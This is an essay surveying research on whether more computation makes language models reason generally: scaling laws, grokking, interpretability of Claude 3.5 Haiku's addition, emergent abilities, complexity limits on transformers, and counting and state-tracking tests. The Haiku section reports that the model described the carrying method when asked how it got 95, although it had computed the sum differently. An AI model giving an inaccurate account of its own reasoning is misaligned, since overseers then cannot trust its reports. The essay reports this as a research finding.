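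His history is good evidence against the view that extra computation only makes old programs faster. It's weaker evidence about general reasoning, since each success he describes is in a single field. Self-play and modern neural networks were also new methods, so this isn't a history of scaling in the strict sense of keeping the same basic method. The new methods won because they could use computation that older ones would have wasted.

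### The scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with as few as 768 weights and as many as 1.5 billion, on up to 23 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model predicts. They measured each network's average loss per token, which is the same loss as for Solomonoff's predictor but with natural logarithms, so the numbers are smaller than in bits. When nothing else limited a network's performance, doubling its number of weights multiplied the loss by about 0.95. The network's shape, such as its number of layers, made little difference.

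Two other findings by Kaplan and colleagues matter more for generality. Larger networks needed fewer examples to reach the same loss, which is a partial answer to the complaint that scaling can't make up for slow learning. When the networks were tested on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher than on the training distribution by a roughly constant amount, but it fell at about the same rate as the networks grew.

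Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger networks. With ten times the compute, they would have made the network 5.5 times as large and used only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, so that ten times the compute would mean about 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. So even within the scaling view, results depend on how developers divide compute between size and text, as well as on how much compute they have.

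Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in a formula for the loss *L* of a network with *N* weights after training on *D* tokens:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

- ***E*** is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. After "My sister's name is", even a perfect reasoner can only guess.
- ***A*/*N*<sup>α</sup>** is the extra loss that comes from having only *N* weights, since a limited network can't match the ideal predictor however long it trains.
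- ***B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>** is the extra loss that comes from training on only *D* tokens, with a limited number of adjustments.

*A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the training runs. The published estimates were faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from a graph and found that the program fitting the formula had stopped too early. Their corrected values are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They give the following predictions, where Chinchilla is the middle row and each row takes about 100 times the compute of the one above:

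| Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.173 | 0.356 | 11.4% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 | 13.9% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 | 15.2% |

The last column is a geometric mean, which would be 16.2% at the floor. The bottom row is only a rough guide, because the largest models used to fit the formula had about 16 billion weights. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the data it was fitted to well, but becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated to more compute.

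According to the formula, no finite amount of compute reduces the loss to *E*. But each hundredfold increase in compute shrinks the gap by more than half, whereas counting higher never gets any closer to infinity.

The floor also helps show that Chinchilla can't be a lookup table of its training text. A loss of 1.8172 is about 2.6 bits per token, so 1.4 trillion tokens would take more than 3 trillion bits to store, even with the best possible compression and allowing for some repeated text. At 16 bits each, Chinchilla's 70 billion weights hold about 1.1 trillion bits. Many later models have even less room per token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight is best only for minimizing the loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers often use far more text to get a small model that is cheap to run. The calculation doesn't show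 what a network does instead of storing everything. It could still store the most common parts of its training text and guess at the rest.

### Why falling loss does not measure reasoning

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens can be predicted without reasoning. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a hard problem. If a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 99%, its loss on that token falls by about 4.6, but its average loss falls by less than 0.000005, which is too little to notice on a graph. Loss can also fall without any improvement in reasoning, for example when a model memorizes more names and dates.

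*A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "reasoning" for tasks where a model must transform information in a nontrivial way, such as by deducing something in several steps. A model that does better because someone has given it a missing document isn't necessarily reasoning better.

Someone who holds the scaling view can reply that some tokens are hard to predict without reasoning. The total on an invoice follows from the items above it, and the last line of a proof follows from the earlier lines. As a model learns the easier patterns, more of the remaining loss should come from such tokens, so training should increasingly reward reasoning. This is plausible, but some of the remaining loss also comes from rare facts, and the formula doesn't separate the two sources. To find out whether a network has learned a procedure, researchers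 have to test it on new cases or look inside it.

### Grokking: from stored sums to a method

Researchers have done both with small networks. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small sets of examples generated by simple rules. In some cases, a network learned its training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on examples it hadn't seen. After much more training, it got those right too. Power and colleagues called this "grokking" and found that it took more training when the training set was smaller.

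In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. Its task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total is 113 or more, as on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 plus 50 is 150, which becomes 37.

There are 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them, or about 3,800. A lookup table of those pairs could only guess at the rest, and would be right about once in 113 tries. At first the network did about as badly as that, but by the end it was getting practically all the unseen pairs right. The method they found in its weights works like this:

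1. Put the numbers at equal distances around a circle, so that each step is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. The number 100 is then at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees.
2. Add the two angles. The total is 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees. That is the position of 37, so going round the circle takes care of subtracting 113.
3. Give each possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the angle between its position and the total. The cosine is 1 when the angle is zero and lower otherwise, so 37 gets the highest score.

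The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and adds angles using trigonometric identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. One circle isn't enough in practice, because 38 would score 0.998, almost as much as 37. The network uses five circles with steps of different sizes. If each step is 41 times as large, 38 scores about −0.65 while 37 still scores 1. Adding the scores from all five circles makes the right answer stand out.

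Nobody programmed or suggested this method. Nanda and colleagues checked their explanation by removing parts of the calculation. The network failed when they removed the circles, but did no worse when they removed the other parts.

They also explained the delay. The training program penalized large weights, and the circles need smaller weights than separately stored answers do. The circles formed gradually alongside the stored answers, while the network still did very badly on unseen pairs. Its results improved suddenly later, when training removed the stored answers.

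This experiment shows the scaling view's main argument on a very small scale, because a general procedure replaced a memorized list when the list incurred a larger penalty. But only the amount of training grew. The network stayed the same size, and the researchers chose to penalize large weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, caused grokking in networks that worked with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it for arithmetic-like data, so a network can learn a rule without memorizing first.

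### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

It's much harder to work out what method a full-sized language model uses. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried with one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable approximation of the model and traced which internal features affected its answers.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum, while a separate path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together these can give the exact answer, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the sum must be 95.

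The last-digit path is a kind of lookup table that pairs the digits 6 and 9 with the ending 5. But there are only 100 pairs of digits, and the model can use the same entry for 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and many other sums. The researchers also found the same feature active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, including a list of academic references where the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. A model that had only memorized individual sums would be unlikely to reuse a feature in this way.

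When asked how it got 95, the model described the carrying method that children learn at school, but it had computed the answer another way. A model's explanation of its reasoning is therefore poor evidence of what it did, whether or not the explanation makes it look clever.

The study is evidence that a large model can learn a reusable procedure from predicting text. But it doesn't compare models of different sizes, so it can't show that scale was responsible. The researchers also said that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

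### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If larger models replace stored answers with procedures, one might expect some abilities to appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, collected examples that seemed to fit. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, for example, versions of the language model GPT-3 were almost always wrong until they reached about 13 billion weights, and then their accuracy rose sharply.

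*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right. If that chance is 50%, the whole answer is right only 3% of the time. At 80% it is right 33% of the time, and at 95% it is right 77% of the time. Steady improvement in per-digit accuracy therefore looks like a jump if only fully correct answers count. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement was much smoother. Using a larger set of test questions, they also found some accuracy in small models that had seemed to have none.

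Schaeffer's argument undermines the claim that these jumps prove a sudden change inside the models, but the abilities are still real. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so the difference between 3% and 77% matters to anyone who needs the answer. Grokking also suggests that both sides can be partly right, since the network's accuracy on unseen pairs jumped while the method behind it developed gradually.

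The dispute is still open. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024) lists the poorly understood effects of scale among 18 unsolved problems, and treats whether scaling improves reasoning as a separate open question. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, January 2026) still describes researchers as debating whether the jumps are genuine or depend on the metric.

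The counting argument gets little support whether models acquire abilities gradually or all at once. A model that goes from useless to reliable at addition has acquired the ability in either case. Evidence that the same thing happens in many fields would help the scaling view.

### Uneven changes in larger models

In his own study, Anderson looked for such evidence inside two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. He had them write over 25,000 chains of thought in total, covering school mathematics problems, US Supreme Court cases, graduate-level science questions and programming tasks. At each token, a model's last layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. The hidden states in a chain of thought form a path through a space with thousands of dimensions, and Anderson measured the geometry of these paths.

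His main measure is the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation between hidden states. A lower number means the states follow a simpler pattern. A second measure, alignment, is close to 1 if the paths from start to finish all point in much the same direction.

| Field | Dimensions, smaller model | Dimensions, larger model | Change in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 | +0.22 |
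| Science | 237 | 235 | +0.15 |
| Programming | 115 | 92 | +0.18 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 | −0.01 |

In law, the larger model's states were much simpler and its paths more alike. In mathematics, neither measure changed much. In programming, the states also separated into more distinct clusters, which Anderson thinks may correspond to different strategies. He concludes that scale reorganizes reasoning in some fields but not in others.

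If Anderson is right, this supports the claim that a larger model can be a different procedure instead of a longer list, but it counts against the idea that scale improves a single general ability. The evidence is too weak to establish either point. He takes the main measure at the last token of the question, before the model has written any reasoning, so it describes how the model represents questions. He doesn't compare the two models' accuracy. The models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so size isn't the only difference.

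The figure of 501 appears in three of the eight results, for two fields and two models, which looks more like a ceiling in the calculation than a coincidence. If it is a ceiling, the lack of change in mathematics may mean nothing. Anderson acknowledges that two model sizes from one family can't show whether a change is sudden, and that the sets of questions differ in size, difficulty and format.

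### Are language models the only general reasoners so far?

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild relies on behaviour instead. In *Language and Thought* (2025), he claims that language models are the only AI systems so far to reason with substantial success across many fields. His standard is close to general reasoning, and it also requires conclusions to come from more than memorization.

For example, Rothschild asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. It answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off, depending on the slope and friction. Rothschild calls this unsophisticated but cogent. It assumes the roll is lying on its side, since a roll standing on its end would probably stay where it was. Still, the answer combines facts about tables, paper rolls and gravity, and he says there isn't enough training text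 in the world for models to answer such questions by copying.

One objection is that language models work only in the field of language. Rothschild replies by imagining a fluent but foolish system that, when asked why US states have different birds as mascots, says that birds build nests in many states. This system would have mastered grammar without being able to reason, so a language model that gives a sensible answer must be doing more than applying grammar. He sets aside whether the model has beliefs or understanding and asks only whether its conclusions are reasonable.

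Rothschild also claims that systems trained without language don't reason generally. Programs can play board games or video games superbly, but they need far more practice than people do at each new game. He says a system with no language training would prove him wrong if, for example, it could continue videos in ways that show a good grasp of causes, people and numbers, or learn new games as fast as people do.

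He thinks language makes the difference because it leaves out irrelevant detail. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 192 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. Most of the extra information in the video is useless for working out what to do next. Text has far fewer possible continuations than video, so it is much easier to predict.

This supports the scaling view by giving a reason why predicting text could lead to general reasoning, but it also implies that the same amount of compute may not do so with other data. His evidence comes mostly from systems of about GPT-4's generation. He describes language models as weak at careful work in logic and mathematics, which is no longer true of the best ones. That makes the positive half of his claim easier to defend. The negative half depends on whether anyone has since built a system that meets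 his conditions.

### Does a learned rule hold beyond the range it was trained on?

A critic can accept all of this and object that a learned rule may work only for cases like those in the training data. For example, the network that adds modulo 113 was tested on pairs scattered among its training pairs, all using numbers from 0 to 112. It cannot take 113 as an input, and a table of 12,769 entries would give all the same answers.

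Kripke's "quus" makes the objection more general. If every sum in training used numbers below 57, plus and quus would give the same loss, so the training data wouldn't favour either. A preference for simpler procedures might favour plus, as it favoured circles over stored sums, but the simplest procedure for a network may not be the one people have in mind. Low loss is a reason to trust a model on more data of the same kind, but not on very different data.

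Defenders of the scaling view have two good replies. The first is that many new problems are combinations of familiar parts for a model trained on much of what people have written. Haiku's last-digit feature, for example, turned up both in plain sums and in a list of references. A person who reasons well in a new job also relies largely on things learned elsewhere, and general reasoning requires no more than that.

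The second is that a long problem can consist of short steps that are all within the range of the training data. Adding two 100-digit numbers in columns requires only the 200 possible sums of two digits with or without a carry. A model that writes out a chain of thought could in principle use those 200 cases to add numbers of any length that fits in its memory, much as the add-one machine reuses its six rows.

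But a model that knows the steps also has to keep its place, apply the right step each time and avoid mistakes that spoil everything after them. Chen and colleagues cite findings that longer chains of thought can add redundant steps, let errors build up and lower accuracy. A model trained on short examples may not stay correct on long ones, and two models with the same loss could differ in whether they do.

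## The case that more computation helps only if the right thing grows

Some researchers accept that machines can reason but doubt that larger versions of today's language models will meet the standard for general reasoning. They think something else has to grow or change, such as what a model learns from, how it learns, or how many steps it can take before it answers. Mathematicians have an exact theory only for the number of steps, and according to it, some ways of adding computation achieve far more than others.

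### What critics of scaling think is missing

In an older newsletter post, *Breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeats a criticism he has made since 1998. He grants that current models aren't lookup tables, since they generalize to some degree. But he thinks they have trouble with cases outside the space around their training examples, and that there will always be such cases.

Suppose a network is trained to copy binary numbers, but every number in its training data ends in 0. It might learn to copy every digit except the last, where it always writes 0. It would then copy any even number correctly but turn 1011 into 1010, and training it on a billion more even numbers wouldn't correct this.

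Marcus concludes that AGI needs methods that generalize better beyond their data. He was responding to a preprint on models that handle images as well as text, which found that equal gains in performance took exponentially more data. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that Waymo's driverless cars have now driven more than 200 million miles, so his post's description of driverless cars as "still just demos" is out of date. That is hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, so the cars work, but only after the kind of enormous training Marcus complains about.

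Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs, thinks language models learn from the wrong material. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports his prediction, made in Seoul on 12 October 2026, that the next breakthrough will come from systems that understand and predict the physical world. A teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, he said, but nobody has built a fully self-driving car or a robot that can do a task without any training.

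LeCun wants to build "world models", which predict what will happen if a system acts in a certain way. In his design, as Transformer's article describes it, the system compresses what it sees into a summary without the irrelevant detail, and predicts at that level instead of trying to predict every pixel of a video. A robot running one version moved objects it had never seen before.

LeCun and Rothschild agree that text is much easier to predict than the physical world. Rothschild uses this to explain why language models can reason at all, and LeCun uses it to explain why they won't reach human level.

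LeCun now says that language models do very well at programming and mathematics because both involve predictable sequences. That is a large concession, since mathematics is a standard example of reasoning. Earlier in 2026, The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reported his view that these models only mimic the structure of human language. That view is hard to reconcile with an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture of Erdős.

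His remaining examples are mostly physical skills. A machine could draw sound conclusions in law, medicine and science without being able to drive a car. Supporters of world models suspect that long plans in any field need a better understanding of cause and effect than language models have. If they are right, this weakness would also affect office work.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped demonstrate the power of scaling in 2012 with a network that recognized images. In a 2025 interview quoted by Transformer, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He also named poor generalization as the most basic fault of current models, which need far more examples than people do and still learn less reliably. Sutskever's complaint is much the same as Marcus's, even though he helped make scaling the standard approach.

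The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in 2024 that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They argued that the scaling trend was weaker than it looked, because people had misunderstood what the research on scaling showed, developers were running out of high-quality text, and commercial pressure favoured smaller models.

The shortage of text has mattered less than this suggests. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as programs and proofs. The model tries a task, software checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Transformer's article credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning. That progress doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who were talking about scaling alone, because the training method changed too.

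Critics of scaling can be wrong about every task they call impossible and still be right that the method is inefficient. The forum post *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* describes an imaginary world where companies spend billions on machines that sort lists by insertion, putting each item into its place one at a time. Sceptics say the machines will never sort a million items. The machines eventually do, because insertion works for a list of any length. But the number of steps grows with the square of the length, to around a trillion for a million items, while a better method needs about 20 million. On this view, scaling might work in principle but need too much computation to be practical, because the method wastes much of it.

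### What a transformer can do in one pass

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and runs these lists through a fixed series of layers. Each layer updates all the lists at once, using information from other tokens. The number of layers is the network's depth, and the length of the lists is its width. After the last layer, the network predicts the next token, which completes one pass.

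Updating every token at once makes transformers fast to train. But a result that depends on another usually can't be computed until a later layer. A network with 80 layers performs 80 rounds of updates in each pass, whether its input has ten tokens or a million.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on what such a network can do. They compared transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, each of which switches on if at least a certain number of its inputs are on. A class of problems called TC<sup>0</sup> contains everything that such circuits can solve under two conditions:

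- **Fixed depth.** The longest path from an input to the output has the same number of gates, however long the input is.
- **Polynomial size.** The total number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>.

Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a fixed-depth transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. They assumed that doubling the input length adds only a few bits of precision to each number inside the transformer. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far more precision than any practical computer would use.

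Extra width doesn't remove the limit either. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC<sup>0</sup> even if its width grows as a power of the input length. Exponential growth would be enough, but only because it makes room for a lookup table. A circuit of depth two can answer any yes-or-no question if it has a separate gate for each input whose answer is yes, plus one gate to combine them. With forty yes-or-no facts as input, that could take a trillion gates, the same as the number of organs Descartes's machine would need.

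TC<sup>0</sup> includes some nontrivial problems, such as adding or multiplying a long list of whole numbers. To show that a problem is outside TC<sup>0</sup>, Merrill and Sabharwal have to rely on an unproven assumption. For the problem of following swaps, they assume that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than NC<sup>1</sup>, a class whose circuits use simple gates but can get slowly deeper as the input gets longer. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved that even one problem with a reasonably fast algorithm is outside TC<sup>0</sup>.

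Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that the theorem's limit applies only once the input is long enough, so a transformer may still easily solve a hard problem on small inputs.

### Following five cups

In one puzzle, five cups stand in a row and someone keeps swapping them, two at a time. You hear the list of swaps and have to say where each cup ends up. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use a version of this problem with balls and explain that following chess moves or the variables in a computer program can be just as hard.

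| Swap | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Places 1 and 3 | C | B | A | D | E |
| Places 3 and 5 | C | B | E | D | A |
| Places 2 and 4 | C | D | E | B | A |
| Places 1 and 4 | B | D | E | C | A |

The order of the swaps matters. After the first two, cup A is in place 5, but if they had happened in the opposite order, it would be in place 3. So counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough. With only two cups, counting would be enough, because they have changed places exactly when the number of swaps is odd.

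Five is the smallest number of cups for which the problem is this hard. With four or fewer, shortcuts work at a fixed depth. The mathematician David Barrington proved in the 1980s that any problem in NC<sup>1</sup> can be turned into one about rearranging five objects. If a transformer of fixed depth could follow five cups through any number of swaps in one pass, TC<sup>0</sup> would contain all of NC<sup>1</sup>, which most experts believe it does not.

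In one pass, a network's best approach is to combine swaps in pairs. The first two swaps in the table together move the cup in place 1 to place 5, the one in place 5 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1. The network can combine the third and fourth swaps at the same time. Each later round combines the previous results in pairs, so a result covers four swaps after the second round and eight after the third. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal proved a formula in 2025 that gives 45 layers as enough for a thousand swaps and 85 for a million. But if the conjecture is true, a network with any fixed number of layers will fail on some series that is too long for it.

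Now suppose the model writes down the arrangement after each swap and can read what it has written. At each step, it needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap. There are 120 arrangements and ten possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries would cover every step. A thousand swaps take a thousand steps, and the network needs no extra layers. Like the add-one machine, it applies a short table repeatedly to its own results.

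*Statler* (2023) tested GPT-3 on a similar game with three cups and a ball. The model did much better when it wrote down the state after each swap, and the improvement grew with the number of swaps. A fixed-depth network can track three cups, so the theorem doesn't explain this improvement, and writing down the state apparently helped for more ordinary reasons.

In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave ten recent models a harder version, in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found every person's final room in all five test documents. Four of the other models got none right. Sonnet typically wrote about 3,100 tokens of reasoning for 100 swaps and 27,700 for 1,000, so its chain of thought grew roughly in proportion to the number of swaps. Nemotron-3-Ultra,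 one of the four models that got none right, reached its limit of 32,768 tokens every time without giving an answer. Five documents are too few to rank the models reliably, but they do show that some language models can follow a very long series of swaps.

### How much a chain of thought adds

The cup problem needs about one written step per swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what transformers can do with different numbers of steps. The table includes their stricter 2025 limit for short chains.

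| Written steps for an input of length *n* | Steps if *n* is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| In proportion to log *n* | About 10 | Still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| In proportion to *n* | About 1,000 | Also any problem that needs only a fixed number of internal states, including the five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | A million for *n*<sup>2</sup> | Exactly the problems in P |

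P is the class of problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. It includes solving systems of linear equations and working out what follows from a list of simple if-then rules. Computer scientists often treat P as a rough definition of the problems computers can solve in a reasonable time.

To prove this, Merrill and Sabharwal showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, with one written step for each step of the machine. The chain of thought records what the machine has written and where. To find what is on a square of the tape, the transformer looks back for the last time the machine wrote there. Conversely, a Turing machine can imitate *t* steps of a transformer's chain in roughly *t*<sup>2</sup> + *n*<sup>2</sup> steps. So a chain of thought gives a transformer the power of an ordinary computer,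 but no more.

The proof makes small changes to the standard transformer design and uses an idealized form of attention, the mechanism that takes in information from other tokens. Other researchers have reached a similar conclusion for networks whose numbers have a fixed precision, as real ones do, according to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). The amount of computation is a bigger problem. Each written step takes a full pass through the network, so a million steps, which may be few for a computer program, is a lot for a language model. Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

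### Width, depth and loops

In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal also tested how these limits affect training. They trained networks on 100 million series of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects, and had the networks give the result of each series in one pass. Some networks differed only in depth and others only in width. For each size, they recorded the longest series on which the best network was at least 95% accurate.

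- **Depth.** Each time they added about five layers, the networks could follow a series twice as long. Their formula gives about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and about 310 for 24.
- **Width.** Each time they doubled the width, the networks could follow only about seven more rearrangements. With 6 layers, the formula gives about 23 for a width of 512 and about 30 for a width of 1,024.

If the formula for width held far beyond the sizes tested, a six-layer network would need a width of hundreds of trillions to match the 24-layer one. Of these results, this comes closest to the counting-to-infinity argument. Someone who could only widen the network would gain about seven rearrangements with each doubling. But adding layers is also just adding computation, and it works much better.

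Depth can also grow without adding any weights. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, and can run it more often for a longer input. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a number of loops proportional to log *n* is enough for the cup problem, whereas that many written steps would not be. It is also enough to determine whether a route exists between two points in a network, which is similar to checking whether a conclusion follows through a long series of links. For 1,000 points, their design has the equivalent of 38 layers, but it also needs a billion blank tokens as working space, which makes it impractical in that form. If another common conjecture is true, this number of loops isn't enough for some problems in P, so it can't replace long chains of thought.

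In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that scale and reasoning might fundamentally conflict. Transformers process all the tokens in parallel, which lets developers train them on huge amounts of text but also limits what they can compute in a single pass. Any equally parallel design might have the same weakness.

Merrill and colleagues found some support for this in 2024. State-space models, a rival design that seems to update a memory as it reads, had much the same limit as transformers. An older type of network, which actually updates its memory one token at a time, learned to follow rearrangements of five objects with a single layer. But they found a small change that let a state-space model learn the task with one layer while remaining about as parallel as before. The conflict may be avoidable, although they left open whether the changed design would work in a large language model.

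### When memory has no limit

A transformer can attend only to the tokens in its context window, which is limited in size. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans showed that a language model can imitate a universal machine if it has an external memory. The weakness of this result is that ordinary software did some of the computing, since it read the model's output and managed the memory.

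Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) did without that software in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Their model works on a string of symbols that can be longer than its context window. At each step, it reads the symbols at the front and adds its output to the end, then the window moves forward one symbol. If the string is *abcd* and the rule for *ab* is "write *e*", the next step starts from *bcde*. This process closely resembles the tag systems that the smallest universal machines simulate.

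Schuurmans and colleagues translated one of Neary and Woods's small universal machines into 2,027 rules of this kind. They wrote a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and checked that the model applied every rule correctly when it always chose the most probable token. Each rule depends on only two symbols, so a finite number of checks was enough to show that the model could run any program.

This doesn't contradict the limit on a single pass, because the model makes a new pass for every step and the string can grow forever. A chatbot, by contrast, normally continues from the end of its text and stops at a maximum length. A string that grows forever would also need unlimited storage.

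The result partly answers one of LeCun's complaints. The News International reports him as saying that language models lack a lasting memory and work only within a fixed context window. Engineers can add storage, which in principle is enough to make a model universal. But the model learns nothing from the added storage, since its weights stay the same. In this proof, a lookup table of 2,027 entries could do everything the model does, and someone still has to supply the program, as with Rogozhin's machine.

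### Why training may not find the procedure

All these proofs show what some set of weights could do, but not that training will find those weights. Training can produce a method that works on the training data and fails elsewhere. The network that always writes 0 at the end has plenty of capacity for the correct rule, but its training data never required it.

Lee asked a model with 27 billion weights for the result of two rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, it was right 3 times out of 100 and usually repeated the second rearrangement. When it wrote out its steps, it was right 96 times. Lack of depth can't easily explain the failure, because Merrill and Sabharwal's six-layer networks could follow about 23 rearrangements in one pass after training only on that task. The larger model's training had probably never done much to reward it for solving such problems without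 writing out the steps.

Even when training succeeds, different runs may produce different methods. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow rearrangements and examined how they did it. Some models combined the rearrangements in pairs, as in the one-pass solution to the cup problem. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements, then used a similar pairing method to choose among the rest. The second method was sometimes much less reliable on long series.

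Chance largely determined which method a model learned, so two models trained in the same way could differ on long series. But each method had its own pattern of sudden changes in the training loss, so researchers could tell during training which one a model was learning. Mathematicians have begun to prove that training will succeed in some cases. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) is one attempt. Length generalization means applying a procedure correctly to inputs longer than any seen in training.

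This part of the theory bears most directly on Marcus and Sutskever, whose main complaint is about what models learn, not what they could represent. Li and colleagues' results give them some support, since more computation alone wouldn't have determined which method a model learned. But Li and colleagues could push a model towards one method or the other, without making it larger, by first training it on a related task that either encouraged or discouraged the even-or-odd shortcut.

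## What happens when language models count and follow long procedures

Counting tasks and long puzzles can help show whether a language model has learned a rule or memorized a list of answers, because researchers can make the task longer without changing the rule.

### Counting until the model fails

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan showed 126 language model versions a row of identical letters, such as "a, a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were. The models could not run code or use other tools.

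The test began with rows of about 32 letters. At each level, a model counted the letters in each of 16 rows, whose lengths varied at random by up to 20% in either direction. If its average error was below 5% of the level's length, it moved on to longer rows. If not, the test narrowed down the model's limit by trying lengths between the longest level it had passed and the shortest it had failed. Because the lengths varied, a model couldn't pass by always guessing the same round number.

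Every model had a counting limit far below the amount of text it could accept. Answers were almost perfect up to that limit, then suddenly became erratic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave numbers like 500, 1,000 and 2,000 even when the true count was far from them. About 5% of all replies contained no valid single number. Some were blank, and others copied the question. Reasoning versions of the models often used several times as many tokens but counted only slightly further, and sometimes less far.

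Dai and Fan concluded that the models weren't applying the rule "add one". They thought each model passed through a finite series of count-like internal states, like someone counting on their fingers, and that it guessed once it had used them all. If they are right, a model's counting resembles Kripke's "quus", which agrees with addition only up to a certain number.

### Inside Gemma 3 27B

To look for these states, Dai and Fan examined Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with public weights. It first miscounted at 27 letters. For somewhat longer rows, it answered 60 for many different lengths, and for still longer rows it answered 100.

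The researchers recorded the numbers inside the model just before it began its reply. While the answers were right, one combination of these numbers rose in a straight line with the count. This pattern disappeared at the point where the answers went wrong.

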